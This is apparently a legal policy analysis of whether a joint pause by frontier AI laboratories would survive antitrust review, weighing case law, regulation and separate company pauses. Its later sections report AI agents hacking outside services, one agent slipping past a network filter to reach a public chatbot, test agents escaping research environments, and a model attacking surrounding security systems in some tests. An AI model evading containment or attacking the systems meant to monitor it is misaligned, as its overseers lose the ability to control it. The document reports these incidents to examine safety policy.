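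In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), Epic, the maker of *Fortnite*, challenged Apple's requirement that iPhone apps be distributed through its App Store, where human reviewers check them for fraud and other dangers. Epic proposed the system Apple uses on Mac computers, where Apple scans programs automatically and certifies them as safe but lets developers distribute them anywhere. The Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling that this would not protect iPhone users as well, because it left out the human review. Carrier and Lemley object that the trial judge had elsewhere described a version of the Mac system as a "particularly compelling" option. The case suggests that plaintiffs should work out an alternative in detail and compare its protection with that of the existing restraint, even if the defendant already uses the alternative for another product.

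In *Buist*, the court would also have to assume the same outsiders when assessing the pause and its alternatives. If Meta's progress reduces a twelve-month pause to two months of real delay, it would probably weaken any other measure that binds only the same four companies. A plaintiff cannot fairly compare the pause as it works in practice with an alternative that assumes everyone cooperates. Nor can the signatories dismiss an alternative because outsiders would undermine it, if outsiders undermine the pause just as much.

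### Chiropractors and student aid

Two cases come closer to the laboratories' position, because the defendants said they were protecting people or serving a social purpose. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, chiropractors sued the main professional body for doctors over a rule in its code of ethics that forbade doctors to associate professionally with practitioners who did not use scientific methods. The association applied the rule to all chiropractors, so doctors could not refer patients to them or work alongside them. The association said it was protecting patients from unscientific treatment.

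In 1983 the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed the association to raise patient care as a defence, but only if it could prove four things: that its concern for scientific method was genuine, that this concern was objectively reasonable, that it was the main motive for the boycott, and that the association could not have satisfied it in a way that restricted competition less. At the second trial, in 1987, the judge accepted that the concern was genuine, but she was not persuaded that it had been reasonable throughout the boycott or that the association had needed a boycott to act on it. The association could have run a public education campaign, and it had no evidence that it had tried one and failed, or that it could not afford one. The appeals court upheld her decision in 1990.

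The association lost on the question of alternatives partly because it had the burden of proof, which most courts today would put on the chiropractors. Even so, laboratories would be wise to record which other measures they considered before agreeing to a pause, and why those measures were inadequate. Public education is also a weaker alternative for AI than it was for chiropractic. A patient who has heard the doctors' warnings can decide whether to visit a chiropractor, but a warning to ChatGPT subscribers does little to protect a hospital that a runaway agent might attack, because the hospital has no say in whether they use ChatGPT.

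*United States v. Brown University* (1993) concerned an agreement that its members needed because each feared what the others would do. The eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and not to compete for the best students with merit scholarships. They met every spring to compare how much they expected the families of shared applicants to pay, and settled any differences. They also policed the agreement, and Princeton ended a programme of $1,000 merit-based research grants after other members complained.

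The Justice Department sued, and only MIT went to trial. MIT argued that bidding for top students would use up money that allowed poorer students to attend. The trial court condemned the agreement after an abbreviated review, but the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ordered a full one. The appeals court distinguished the engineers' and dentists' cases because MIT claimed that the agreement gave poor students choices they would not otherwise have had. If MIT could prove this benefit, the government would have to show that a substantially less restrictive alternative could produce comparable benefits.

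The courts never decided whether a less restrictive alternative existed, because the two sides settled in December 1993. The settlement allowed universities that admitted students regardless of their means to keep agreeing to give aid only for need and to use common principles for assessing it. They could no longer discuss what a particular applicant should pay. Congress put similar terms into a temporary antitrust exemption in 1994 and kept renewing it until 2022.

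*Brown* is more encouraging for the laboratories, because the court was willing to consider that unrestrained competition might leave some people worse off. But MIT could name the customers who benefited, and they were in the same market as the students who lost merit scholarships. A pause mostly takes choices away from customers. The settlement also kept the shared principles and removed the part of the agreement that fixed what individual customers paid. A plaintiff could propose a similar arrangement for AI, with common safety standards but no agreement on how quickly anyone releases a model.

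### Alternatives that work less well

Courts often assume that the plaintiff's alternative is as effective as the restraint, but Hemphill observes that most alternatives achieve less. He calls an alternative dominant if it restricts competition less and is at least as effective. A court that finds one can condemn the restraint without weighing the restraint's benefits against its harms. One example is ASCAP, a society that licenses songs to American radio stations. Its members originally gave it the exclusive right to license their songs, which prevented them from competing on price. When the society let members sell their own licences too, radio stations could still buy a single licence for all its songs, but they could also deal directly with songwriters.

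If outsiders start four months behind and keep to the normal pace, a four-month pause is a dominant alternative to a twelve-month one, because both produce four months of delay. A three-month pause is not dominant, because it produces only three. It would, however, cut customers' wait for better models from twelve months to three. The Ninth Circuit would probably still reject it, since three-quarters of the benefit is not virtually all of it. Hemphill would allow a court to ask whether the extra month of delay is worth nine more months of waiting.

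Hemphill thinks courts already make such trade-offs without saying so. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors had jointly set maximum fees, which they said kept insurance premiums down. The Supreme Court replied that insurers could set the fees instead, though it conceded that doctors might do it more efficiently. In 2014, a trial court rejected a merger of medical practices in Idaho because it believed contracts between independent practices could coordinate patients' care just as well. Hemphill finds this doubtful because earlier attempts at coordination without a merger had failed.

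The Idaho case also shows how much the burden of proof matters when nobody knows what works. The plaintiffs' own expert said it was still unclear whether a looser affiliation would be as effective as the merger. The merging practices probably lost because the court required them to prove that no alternative existed. Hemphill argues that plaintiffs should instead have to prove that one exists, in merger cases as well as under the rule of reason. Uncertainty about what makes AI safer would hurt the laboratories at the second step, where they have to prove a benefit, but help them at the third.

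He would also limit the alternatives a plaintiff can use. An alternative should be practical and, ideally, already tried by a company in a similar position. He therefore criticises the trial judge in *O'Bannon* for accepting an untested trust fund. The defendants should also be likely to choose the alternative over doing nothing. Suppose a pause does more good than harm, but a court strikes it down because a joint research programme would have been better still. If the laboratories then race instead of setting up the programme, the ruling has made things worse. A plaintiff would therefore need some evidence that the laboratories would adopt the alternative.

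Hemphill also proposes that antitrust courts borrow a test from constitutional cases, in which American judges ask whether a law covers too little to achieve its supposed purpose, as well as whether it restricts too much. A large gap in coverage suggests that the purpose is a pretext. A plaintiff could then argue that a pause that leaves out Meta and every Chinese laboratory cannot really be about safety. The signatories would have a fairly good reply, since they cannot bind developers that refuse to join. The argument would be stronger if they had turned away a developer that wanted to join, or had exempted their own most profitable work.

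Other scholars think courts give alternatives too much weight. Nachbar, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that the inquiry's boundaries are "indescribable" and that judges who look for a less restrictive alternative will end up demanding the least restrictive one. He also argues that the Supreme Court had never made alternatives a separate part of the rule of reason before its recent decisions. Feldman complains that courts now examine how well a restraint fits its purpose, when they should measure its net effect on competition. He calls the result a "muddled and incoherent guessing game".

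Hemphill replies that a surgeon who saves a patient's life but carelessly maims him cannot defend himself by saying that the patient would have died without the operation. If courts asked only whether a restraint was better than nothing, companies could also design agreements that passed on just enough benefit to satisfy the court and keep the rest for themselves. These are good reasons to consider alternatives, but they do not fully answer Nachbar, because a judge with no technical training would have to predict how well an untried safety measure would work on models that do not yet exist.

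### The disputed fourth step

If the plaintiff fails to find a good enough alternative, the restraint has a real benefit that nobody can obtain in a less harmful way, but its harm may still be much greater than that benefit. Some courts weigh the two at a fourth step, and others rule for the defendant without weighing them.

The Supreme Court caused much of this disagreement. In *Ohio v. American Express* and *Alston*, it listed three steps for the rule of reason and did not mention balancing. Carrier and Lemley point out that neither case required the Court to decide whether balancing is a fourth step, and that all three authorities the Court cited in *American Express* include it. The federal appeals courts in Boston, New York and Cincinnati have nevertheless left balancing out of recent decisions. The American Antitrust Institute wants the agencies to say in any new guidelines that the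 rule of reason has four steps.

In *Epic*, the Ninth Circuit kept the fourth step, which requires a court to balance a restraint's harms against its benefits when no alternative qualifies. The court expected this balancing usually to confirm that the restraint is lawful, and it upheld Apple's victory even though the trial judge had not done any formal balancing. One judge dissented on this point and would have sent the case back.

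For a pause that outsiders can undermine, the fourth step may be the plaintiffs' best chance. Suppose a pause makes customers wait twelve months and produces four months of delay, and no alternative comes close to producing four. Under the three-step version the signatories win, however small the benefit and however large the harm. A court would ask whether four months of delay justify a twelve-month wait only if it reached the fourth step. There is no agreed way to compare the two, so a judge might well prefer the brief confirmation that *Epic* allows.

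Few rule-of-reason cases get past the first step. Of the 897 that Carrier counted in American courts between 1977 and 2021, 809 ended there because the plaintiff did not prove substantial harm to competition. Courts balanced harms against benefits in only 26. They must have decided the other 62, about 7 percent, at the second or third step. Hemphill notes that the earlier counts leave out rulings that merely allowed a case to continue, so they probably miss some instances of balancing.

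Most of the plaintiffs who lost at the first step were challenging agreements that had not visibly harmed competition. A pause openly limits output, so these figures do not mean that it would have a 90 percent chance of surviving. But they suggest that the *Buist* plaintiffs should worry first about proving that an agreement exists and that it delayed something. If they prove both, the comparison with alternatives is much more likely to decide their case than it is in antitrust litigation generally.

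### Indispensability in Europe

Under Article 101(3), the signatories would have to show that no less restrictive means would be enough. Doubt about whether an alternative would work therefore counts against them, whereas in an American court it would usually count against the plaintiff.

The best-known successful example is *CECED*, a European Commission decision published in 2000 and named after the trade association of Europe's domestic appliance makers. Companies with over 95 percent of European washing-machine sales had agreed to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient models, which accounted for about a tenth of sales. The agreement would remove the cheapest machines from the shops, but the Commission calculated that buyers of the more efficient ones would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within nine to 40 months. It also estimated that the environmental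 benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra purchase cost.

In *CECED*, the European Commission then considered whether the industry could have relied on an overall efficiency target, information campaigns or eco-labels instead of an agreement. It concluded that these would achieve less, partly because people who buy a washing machine do not pay for the pollution it causes. The laboratories could make the same argument about customers who do not pay for the damage an AI agent does to others. The Commission's view that informing customers was not an adequate substitute for an agreement is roughly the opposite of what the American court decided in *Wilk*.

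However, the washing-machine makers had almost no outsiders to worry about. They also agreed to give up their worst products but could still compete on price and develop better machines, whereas signatories to a pause would hold back their best products. The EU also did not yet have the emissions trading system that later led the Dutch authority to give the coal agreement no credit for its carbon saving. If the Commission decided *CECED* today, it would have to ask whether power stations elsewhere would use the allowances that the new machines saved.

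The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements. They define sustainability through an open-ended list of aims, from reducing pollution to animal welfare. Signatories could try to add the prevention of AI disasters, though the Commission has not said that it would agree. The guidelines start from the principle that each company should decide for itself how to achieve such aims. Companies may cooperate if they can show that they would not reach the same result separately, for instance because the first to act would lose customers to rivals who did not. That matches how the laboratories describe their race. But where the law already requires companies to meet a specific target, an agreement is normally not indispensable unless it lets them meet the target at a lower cost.

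The guidelines also let companies count benefits to society, provided that the customers harmed by the restraint overlap substantially with the people who benefit. Subscribers to AI services would share in a reduced risk of disaster, so the laboratories might satisfy this condition more easily than the *Philadelphia National Bank* rule in the United States. The laboratories would still have to show that the subscribers' share of the benefit makes up for what the subscribers lose.

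The Commission offers a limited assurance that it is unlikely to object to agreed sustainability standards. The standard must be open to any company that wants to join, and it must not oblige anyone else to comply. It must also either avoid a significant increase in price or reduction in quality, or involve companies with no more than 20 percent of the market. A pause among the leading laboratories would probably fail this last condition, because customers would get worse models than they otherwise would. Signatories also could not impose the standard on outsiders to prevent leakage without losing the assurance.

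### The missing American guidelines

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published comparable guidelines for American companies on collaborations among competitors. The agencies said they would credit a benefit only if the companies could not achieve it by "practical, significantly less restrictive means". They would generally not challenge collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024 and told companies to consult the statutes and case law instead. They opened an inquiry into a replacement on 23 February 2026 and were still taking comments in May.

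The International Center for Law & Economics wants the 20 percent threshold back. It reports concerns that antitrust uncertainty discourages laboratories from testing one another's unreleased models, and says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been unsure what they may tell one another about attempts to distil their models. The American Antitrust Institute opposes any such threshold because it thinks powerful companies would structure their business to meet it. It also wants the agencies to state that benefits in one market cannot excuse harm in another, which would rule out much of the safety case for a pause.

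This disagreement matters more for joint testing than for a pause. Even the old 20 percent threshold did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, and the four *Buist* defendants together would surely exceed it in any market a court was likely to define. New guidelines could still make a pause harder to defend. If the agencies confirmed that laboratories may test one another's unreleased models, the laboratories could no longer say they had been afraid to try joint testing.

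## Regulation as the alternative

The *Buist* plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress to slow the industry down, so regulation is likely to be the first alternative a court hears about. In the taxi town, the three firms could ask the council for a midnight curfew on all taxis, which would have the advantage of binding the fourth firm too. But they cannot pass the curfew themselves, and if the council refuses, tired drivers stay on the road.

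### Whether a law is open to companies that cannot pass it

The plaintiffs can cite several Supreme Court decisions. The Court told the engineers to take their argument against competition to Congress, and it refused to let the dressmakers of the Fashion Originators' Guild act as a private regulator. In *Maricopa County*, it said that insurers rather than doctors could set maximum fees, and so accepted an alternative that someone other than the defendants would have to carry out.

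Anthropic and OpenAI could also lobby together for a law requiring a slowdown, without the legal risk of agreeing to one themselves. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, competitors who jointly try to persuade the government to restrict competition do not violate the Sherman Act, even if their purpose is to hurt rivals. The Supreme Court established this in two cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had paid for a publicity campaign to turn voters and legislators against trucking companies. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), large coal companies and a union had urged the Secretary of Labor to make firms selling coal to a federally owned power company pay a minimum wage that smaller mines would struggle to afford.

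That protection would not cover a pause meant to put pressure on Congress. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers*, the Court held that *Noerr* did not protect the lawyers' boycott, even though they wanted a law raising their fees. The laboratories also could not rely on the doctrine if they wrote a private safety code and hoped that legislatures would adopt it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. Many state and local governments routinely adopted that code as law, but the Court still refused to treat the vote as lobbying.

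The signatories reply that a law cannot delay AI development until it passes. Amodei made a similar point in September, writing that "passing laws can take time" and that companies should set standards in parallel, according to The Indian Express. Hemphill's requirement that an alternative be practical also helps the signatories, because the companies can only lobby for a law, and Congress decides whether to pass it.

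The signatories can reply at the third step of the rule of reason that regulation is unavailable in practice. This is a good reply, but it may not save the pause. In *Professional Engineers*, the Court sent the engineers to Congress because it thought only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous, and it did not ask whether Congress was likely to agree with them. A court could therefore accept the signatories' reply and still reject their justification at the second step.

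Regulation sometimes works. After ACM objected to the Dutch coal agreement, the government set a minimum efficiency standard that the five old plants could not meet.

### How a statute compares with a private pause

A statute's main advantage is that unwilling American developers have to obey it. A six-month pause by the four *Buist* defendants would delay the world's best capability by only about two months if Meta is two months behind and keeps developing at the normal pace. If Congress imposed the same pause on Meta as well, the nearest outsider would be four to eight months behind, and the delay would rise to between four and six months. A statute also keeps companies from dropping out. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments.

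On these figures, lobbying has some value even when success is uncertain. If the statute would produce four months of delay and the private pause two, a campaign with an even chance of success produces as much delay on average as the pause. If the statute would produce six months, a one-in-three chance is enough. But the law would have to take effect in time, and the Ninth Circuit's requirement that an alternative be "virtually as effective" was not written for alternatives that might never be enacted.

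Customers would lose more under the statute. During the private pause, a subscriber willing to switch to Meta could buy a model better than today's best after about two months. Under the statute, she would wait four to six. The longer delay makes the statute safer, but it also keeps better products from customers for longer, so a statute that stops everyone is hard to call less restrictive than an agreement among four companies. The plaintiffs could answer that the Sherman Act targets private restraints and that Congress may restrict competition as much as it likes. It is unclear which comparison a court would make. The plaintiffs would do better to propose a lighter law, perhaps one that makes companies publish their test results but lets each choose its own release dates. That would clearly restrict competition less, though it might not delay anything.

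A government can also lawfully slow outsiders in ways that private companies cannot. The signatories would risk liability for a group boycott if they persuaded chipmakers not to supply a Chinese laboratory, but Congress can ban the exports. In the delay model, an effective ban would lower r, the outsiders' speed.

The government may not use this power consistently. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Members of Congress from both parties have since tried to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

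### What current and pending laws can stop

Most of the laws that a plaintiff could name require developers to disclose risks and do not let anyone stop training.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop training or release | Foreign developers | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Neither | Yes on paper, but hard to enforce against a company with no American business | Yes, above a size threshold |
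| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Neither | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Neither | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Release in the EU, but not training | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU | Yes, if the model carries systemic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, the safety part of the Great American AI Act | Pending in the House | An emergency shutdown power | At most their American business | Probably few, because of size thresholds |

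The three state laws all require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, describe each new model and report serious incidents (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, considers California's law light by design and says that xAI complies with a barebones document. Illinois also requires independent audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A plaintiff could fairly say that these laws restrict competition much less than a pause. The signatories could answer that the laws let a developer release a model even after publishing an alarming report about it.

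The EU AI Act has more force. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the individual calculations a computer makes). The European Commission can require the developer of such a model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. DeepSeek would have to comply if it wanted to offer such a model in Europe, but it could leave the European market and keep training in China. A recall also does little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

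The federal proposal began in June as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but he opposed it as written because it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The draft's audit rules would have let the government penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor, but they left unclear what would happen if the auditor found the company's safeguards inadequate.

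The sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July. The AI blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, notes that it includes an emergency shutdown power, though he had not studied the whole bill. He worries that nothing would happen if the one Commerce Department official responsible for enforcement had no interest in it. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix safety gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". As introduced, the bill looks better suited to stopping a particular dangerous model than to slowing the industry.

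Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill that would impose a real pause, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. It would bind Meta as well as the *Buist* defendants, but would restrict output far more than those defendants have proposed to do themselves.

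None of these federal bills had become law by the start of December. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws. It would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. President Trump has warned that strict rules would slow American progress, and the Democrats' 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress fall short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto if every member votes. A federal law therefore looks unlikely within the six months of a typical proposed pause.

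The executive branch has shown that it can take a model off the market without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which Bullock says in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw public access altogether. A plaintiff could cite the order as proof that the government can act quickly when it sees a danger. Bullock finds the order less reassuring, because the department relied on powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

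### Amodei's principles for legislation

On 30 November, Amodei published five principles that come closer to a substitute for a pause than any law in force. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarizes them usefully. A developer would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine it for dangers such as loss of control and help with bioweapons. Every frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators.

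The remaining principles concern speed. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. A qualified agency would also set safety requirements for each level of capability and could block the training or use of a model that did not meet them, even if the model posed no immediate threat. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

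The waiting period is meant to stop AI from accelerating its own development. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to build each new model, and its latest model would let it build the next one in a month. If it must wait 90 days before using the latest model, its researchers work at the old speed for three months and finish half the job. The latest model then helps them finish the rest in about two weeks, so the project takes three and a half months, much longer than one month but still well short of six. The example supports Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who says in Common Dreams that nothing Amodei proposes "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

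The wait would harm customers much less than a pause, though, because it would not by itself stop a company from selling the new model immediately. The blocking power is also narrower than a general slowdown, since it applies only to models with inadequate safeguards. Both rules would cover unwilling American companies, and a public agency rather than a group of competitors would decide when work stops. If Congress had already passed them, the *Buist* plaintiffs could point to them as an excellent alternative.

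Congress is far from doing so, and Anthropic's lobbying has not brought it closer. *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, in Business Today, describes a draft that the company had circulated to congressional offices by October. It would have let the government block a model only when a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge for the order, and no other federal agency could have acted on its own. Bullock said in November that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported contained none of the measures in Amodei's essay.

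Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said some of the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. That may be true, but it helps both sides in court. The signatories can say that nobody has yet drafted the law they are supposed to prefer, while the plaintiffs can ask why a company that thought a slowdown was urgent lobbied for something weaker.

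### The regulatory-capture objection

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has argued for more than a year that Anthropic wants regulation to protect itself from competition. Economists call this regulatory capture. The New Indian Express traces the idea to George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

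Sacks's later criticisms are more specific. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he said compulsory approval before release would create a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that China would win while American models waited for approval. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he responded to the November essay by objecting to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, so the rules would reach many smaller developers that are less able to bear the cost.

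Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". In passages quoted by thezvi, he also writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued for harm, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules. These positions would expose Anthropic to more legal risk, which is some evidence against a purely self-serving motive. Albergotti also thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their warnings.

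Changing the threshold might resolve the objection to it, though sincerity does not. If Epoch AI is right that distillation probably saves less than a factor of ten in computing power, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which California and New York use, would still cover most serious outsiders while exempting many of the firms Sacks has in mind. The threshold would need regular updates because a fixed one covers more developers every year as computing budgets grow.

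The worry about evaluators' independence is harder to dismiss. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A company that depends on a client for that much money may hesitate to stop the client's most important project. The Great American AI Act was meant to address this by having a federal agency license auditors and write conflict-of-interest rules.

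Some critics fear that regulation would be too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, in an essay quoted by Common Dreams, that regulators do not know how to judge a model's future dangers reliably, so companies might carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

Under *Noerr*, regulatory capture would not make the lobbying illegal. It matters more when a court asks whether regulation is less restrictive than a pause. A badly designed licensing system could keep new companies out for years, much longer than a six-month pause would. The signatories could use Sacks's argument to make this point against the plaintiffs, but that would be difficult while their own chief executives were asking for the same regulation.

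### What only governments could do about outsiders abroad

Even the strongest American statute would leave Chinese laboratories free to train models. Congress could ban American companies from hosting Chinese models, which would protect American laboratories' sales, but people elsewhere could still use those models. Only an agreement between governments could make both countries' laboratories stop and let each side check that the other had stopped. It could also cover open-weight models before anyone published them, which is the only time a rule can be effective for every copy.

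Checking compliance would be the hardest part of a treaty on AI. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, because other countries could not detect those from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one running an existing model for customers. A treaty would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside data centres, and each government would have to let the other's representatives near some of its most valuable technology.

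Amodei would address the risk that China would not stop by keeping its laboratories short of chips. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in the same article, suggests that this is incomplete. The preprint models a race between two players. In one possible outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to take advantage. In the model, this ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as more damaging, not when its chip supply falls. If that is right, sharing evidence of AI accidents with Beijing may do more to secure a joint pause than further export controls, although the controls could still slow Chinese laboratories in the meantime.

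At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that they planned to take this further at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Before the meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Nothing in that agenda would require either country to delay a model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought anything like an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

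## Separate company policies as the alternative

An AI company can slow down on its own at any time, without persuading Congress or its rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, and a company that stops its own training run has not agreed with anyone. Section 2, on monopolisation, covers conduct by a single company, but a company that holds back its own model does not shut rivals out of the market.

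Separate policies are therefore the *Buist* plaintiffs' strongest alternative to a joint pause. The signatories can't pass a statute, but they control their own training runs. The signatories would also struggle to argue that separate policies restrict competition as much as an agreement, because every rival stays free to win customers from a company that slows down. Two of the four defendants, OpenAI and Anthropic, each slowed down alone in 2026, so the plaintiffs would be proposing something that has already been tried. The parties would dispute whether separate policies are virtually as effective as a joint pause, as the Ninth Circuit requires.

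The policies must actually be separate. A laboratory can safely promise to stop whenever its own model fails a containment test, but a promise to stop for as long as its rivals do is closer to an offer. Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to pause if others verifiably did came close to such an offer. In the taxi town, any owner may send his own drivers home at midnight, but an owner who tells the other two he will do so if they do has started to negotiate.

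### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

OpenAI first paused after its agents hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, as it explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

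OpenAI found signs that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. On 7 August it slowed work on the model and told the White House that the release would be late. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI was the first frontier laboratory to commit to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks.

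The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline store of web pages. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. According to the company's report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they escaped through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved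 another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial and longest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei presents the delay as a voluntary first step towards the rules he wants Congress to pass. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to work such as alignment. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

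Anthropic also adopted an experimental wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for 14 days in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. Suppose a project would take six months without the new model and one month with it. If work continues without the model during the wait, the project would take about six weeks with a 14-day wait and three and a half months with the 90-day wait that Amodei has suggested for a federal law.

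| Company and step | Duration | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Work with less capable models |
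| Anthropic: release of Mythos | February to June | Other releases |
| Anthropic: pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Sales and releases of other models |
| Anthropic: new frontier models in capability research | 14 days for each model | Alignment, security and safety research |

The Mythos entry comes from a post by Amodei on X, quoted by techtrenches.dev, a sceptical software developer's blog. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of its several-month lead by holding the model back.

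Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's agent reached the chatbot and ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic's own delay did not interrupt its releases either, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. Separate pauses have so far taken little from subscribers, which makes them attractive to plaintiffs who say that a joint slowdown would give customers less for their money.

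### Whether the pauses worked

OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when they could not solve a hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. The company ran these tests without its usual production safeguards. It attributes the improvement to several long-running research projects, so the summer pause was not the only cause.

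The pause also did not prevent the next failure, which came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, when a research model got past the network controls. The company's safety case had assumed that its models could not reach the live internet. A joint pause would not have fixed this either, because a promise from Google to stop training would not repair OpenAI's network filter. The company that owns the model has to do nearly all the work of preventing accidents like this.

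OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored models, so it needs more computing than a rival without such monitoring to do the same work. OpenAI also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". It accepted these in August without a promise from anyone, then paused again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to pause again as AI develops.

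### Changing who leads

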